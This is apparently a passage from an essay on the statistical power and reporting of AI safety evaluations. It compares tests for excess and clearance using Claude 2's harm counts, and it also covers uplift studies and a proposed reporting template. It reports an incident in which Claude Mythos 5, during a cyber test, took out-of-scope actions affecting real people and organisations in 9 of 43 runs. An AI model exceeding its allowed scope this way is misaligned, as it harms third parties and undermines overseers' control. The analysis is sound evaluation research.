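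The evidence is also partly secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers saw a lot of private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Otherwise the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's. That is an improvement, but the public still can't check the result the way they could redo a binomial test from two published numbers.

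### What published evaluations leave out

Even when companies count outcomes, they rarely publish enough to run either test. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harms and trials. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so newer ones may be better, and Kaur has yet to publish the full audit. Still, if publishing counts were normal practice, nine documents from four leading companies should have contained more than one such result.

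Bukkapatnam and Karuturi examined evaluations that reported finding no dangerous capability and concluded that several widely cited ones are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. Critics of the test for excess predicted this failure. The verdict depends on how one turns a policy claim into a number, so a company could reply that it had a higher threshold in mind. That reply would be stronger if the company had stated the threshold before the test.

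"Uplift" studies, which measure how much better human volunteers do at a task related to some danger when a model helps them, have the same problem. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, reviewed existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found inadequate sample sizes, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. They think missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they want each study to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that matters, such as a fivefold improvement. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

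Requiring this much power removes most of the difference between the two defaults, as it does with harm rates. The suggested method, equivalence testing, uses two one-sided tests to show that an effect is neither too large nor too small. Safety requires only the first, because a model that makes volunteers much worse at building weapons doesn't add to the risk.

Comparing two models takes even more data than testing one against a fixed limit. Kaur says that safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction in harm. If the old rate was 1%, detecting that reduction with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and a comparison using them would detect the reduction only 23% of the time. A single model that gives no harmful responses to those 520 prompts does pass a test against a 1% limit, so a company with that result would do better to report an upper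 bound on the harm rate than an improvement over its last model.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each category of harm, including the numbers of trials and harms, the dependence between trials, the cost ratio and the strongest claim that the design supports. Kaur says that laboratories already have the data, which is true of the counts but doubtful for some other entries. For example, the template includes how often the procedure draws out harm from a model known to be dangerous and from one known to be acceptable, and few developers will have measured both. Companies could start by publishing the numbers of trials and harms, and what they counted as a trial.

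### Both tests on two published counts

Two results from Anthropic's models show how useful exact counts are to a reader. The 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), an incident report, describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

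Neither document sets a threshold for these counts, so suppose that it is 1% in both cases, and that the trials are independent:

| | Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts | Claude Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 1.2% | 20.9% |
| p-value, test for excess | 0.42 | about 4 in 10 billion |
| p-value, test for clearance | 0.77 | almost 1 |
| One-sided 95% lower bound | 0.42% | 11.4% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 2.8% | 33.7% |
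| Fewest harms that would show excess | 7 | 3 |
| Most harms that would show clearance | 0 | none possible |

For Claude 2, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so the verdict depends on the default. The strongest claim in the model's favour is that fewer than 2.8% of prompts like these would draw a harmful response when the model answers each one five times. The rate per answer is unknown. The test could not have shown a rate below 1% if even one prompt had drawn a harmful response, so it was probably too small for a developer who wanted to prove compliance.

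For Claude Mythos 5, the choice of default makes no difference. The test for excess rejects any threshold up to 11%, so the strongest claim is that the model took unsanctioned actions in more than 11% of runs like these. The restriction to similar runs is important because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models were switched off. All 43 runs also repeated the same challenge, so they provide little evidence about how the model behaves on other cyber tasks.

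The result is also subject to selection bias, because people write incident reports about the tests that went wrong. If this was the worst of 20 evaluations, a Bonferroni correction lowers the 11% bound to about 7%. Even if it was the worst of a million, we could still conclude that the rate exceeds 1%.

The same evaluation could not have shown that the rate was below 1%. Even with no unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, the upper bound would have been 6.7%, and a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have produced that result 65% of the time. This is not a criticism of AISI's test, which was designed to measure the model's hacking ability. But a developer who cited 43 clean runs as evidence that such actions are rare would have been relying almost entirely on the presumption of safety.
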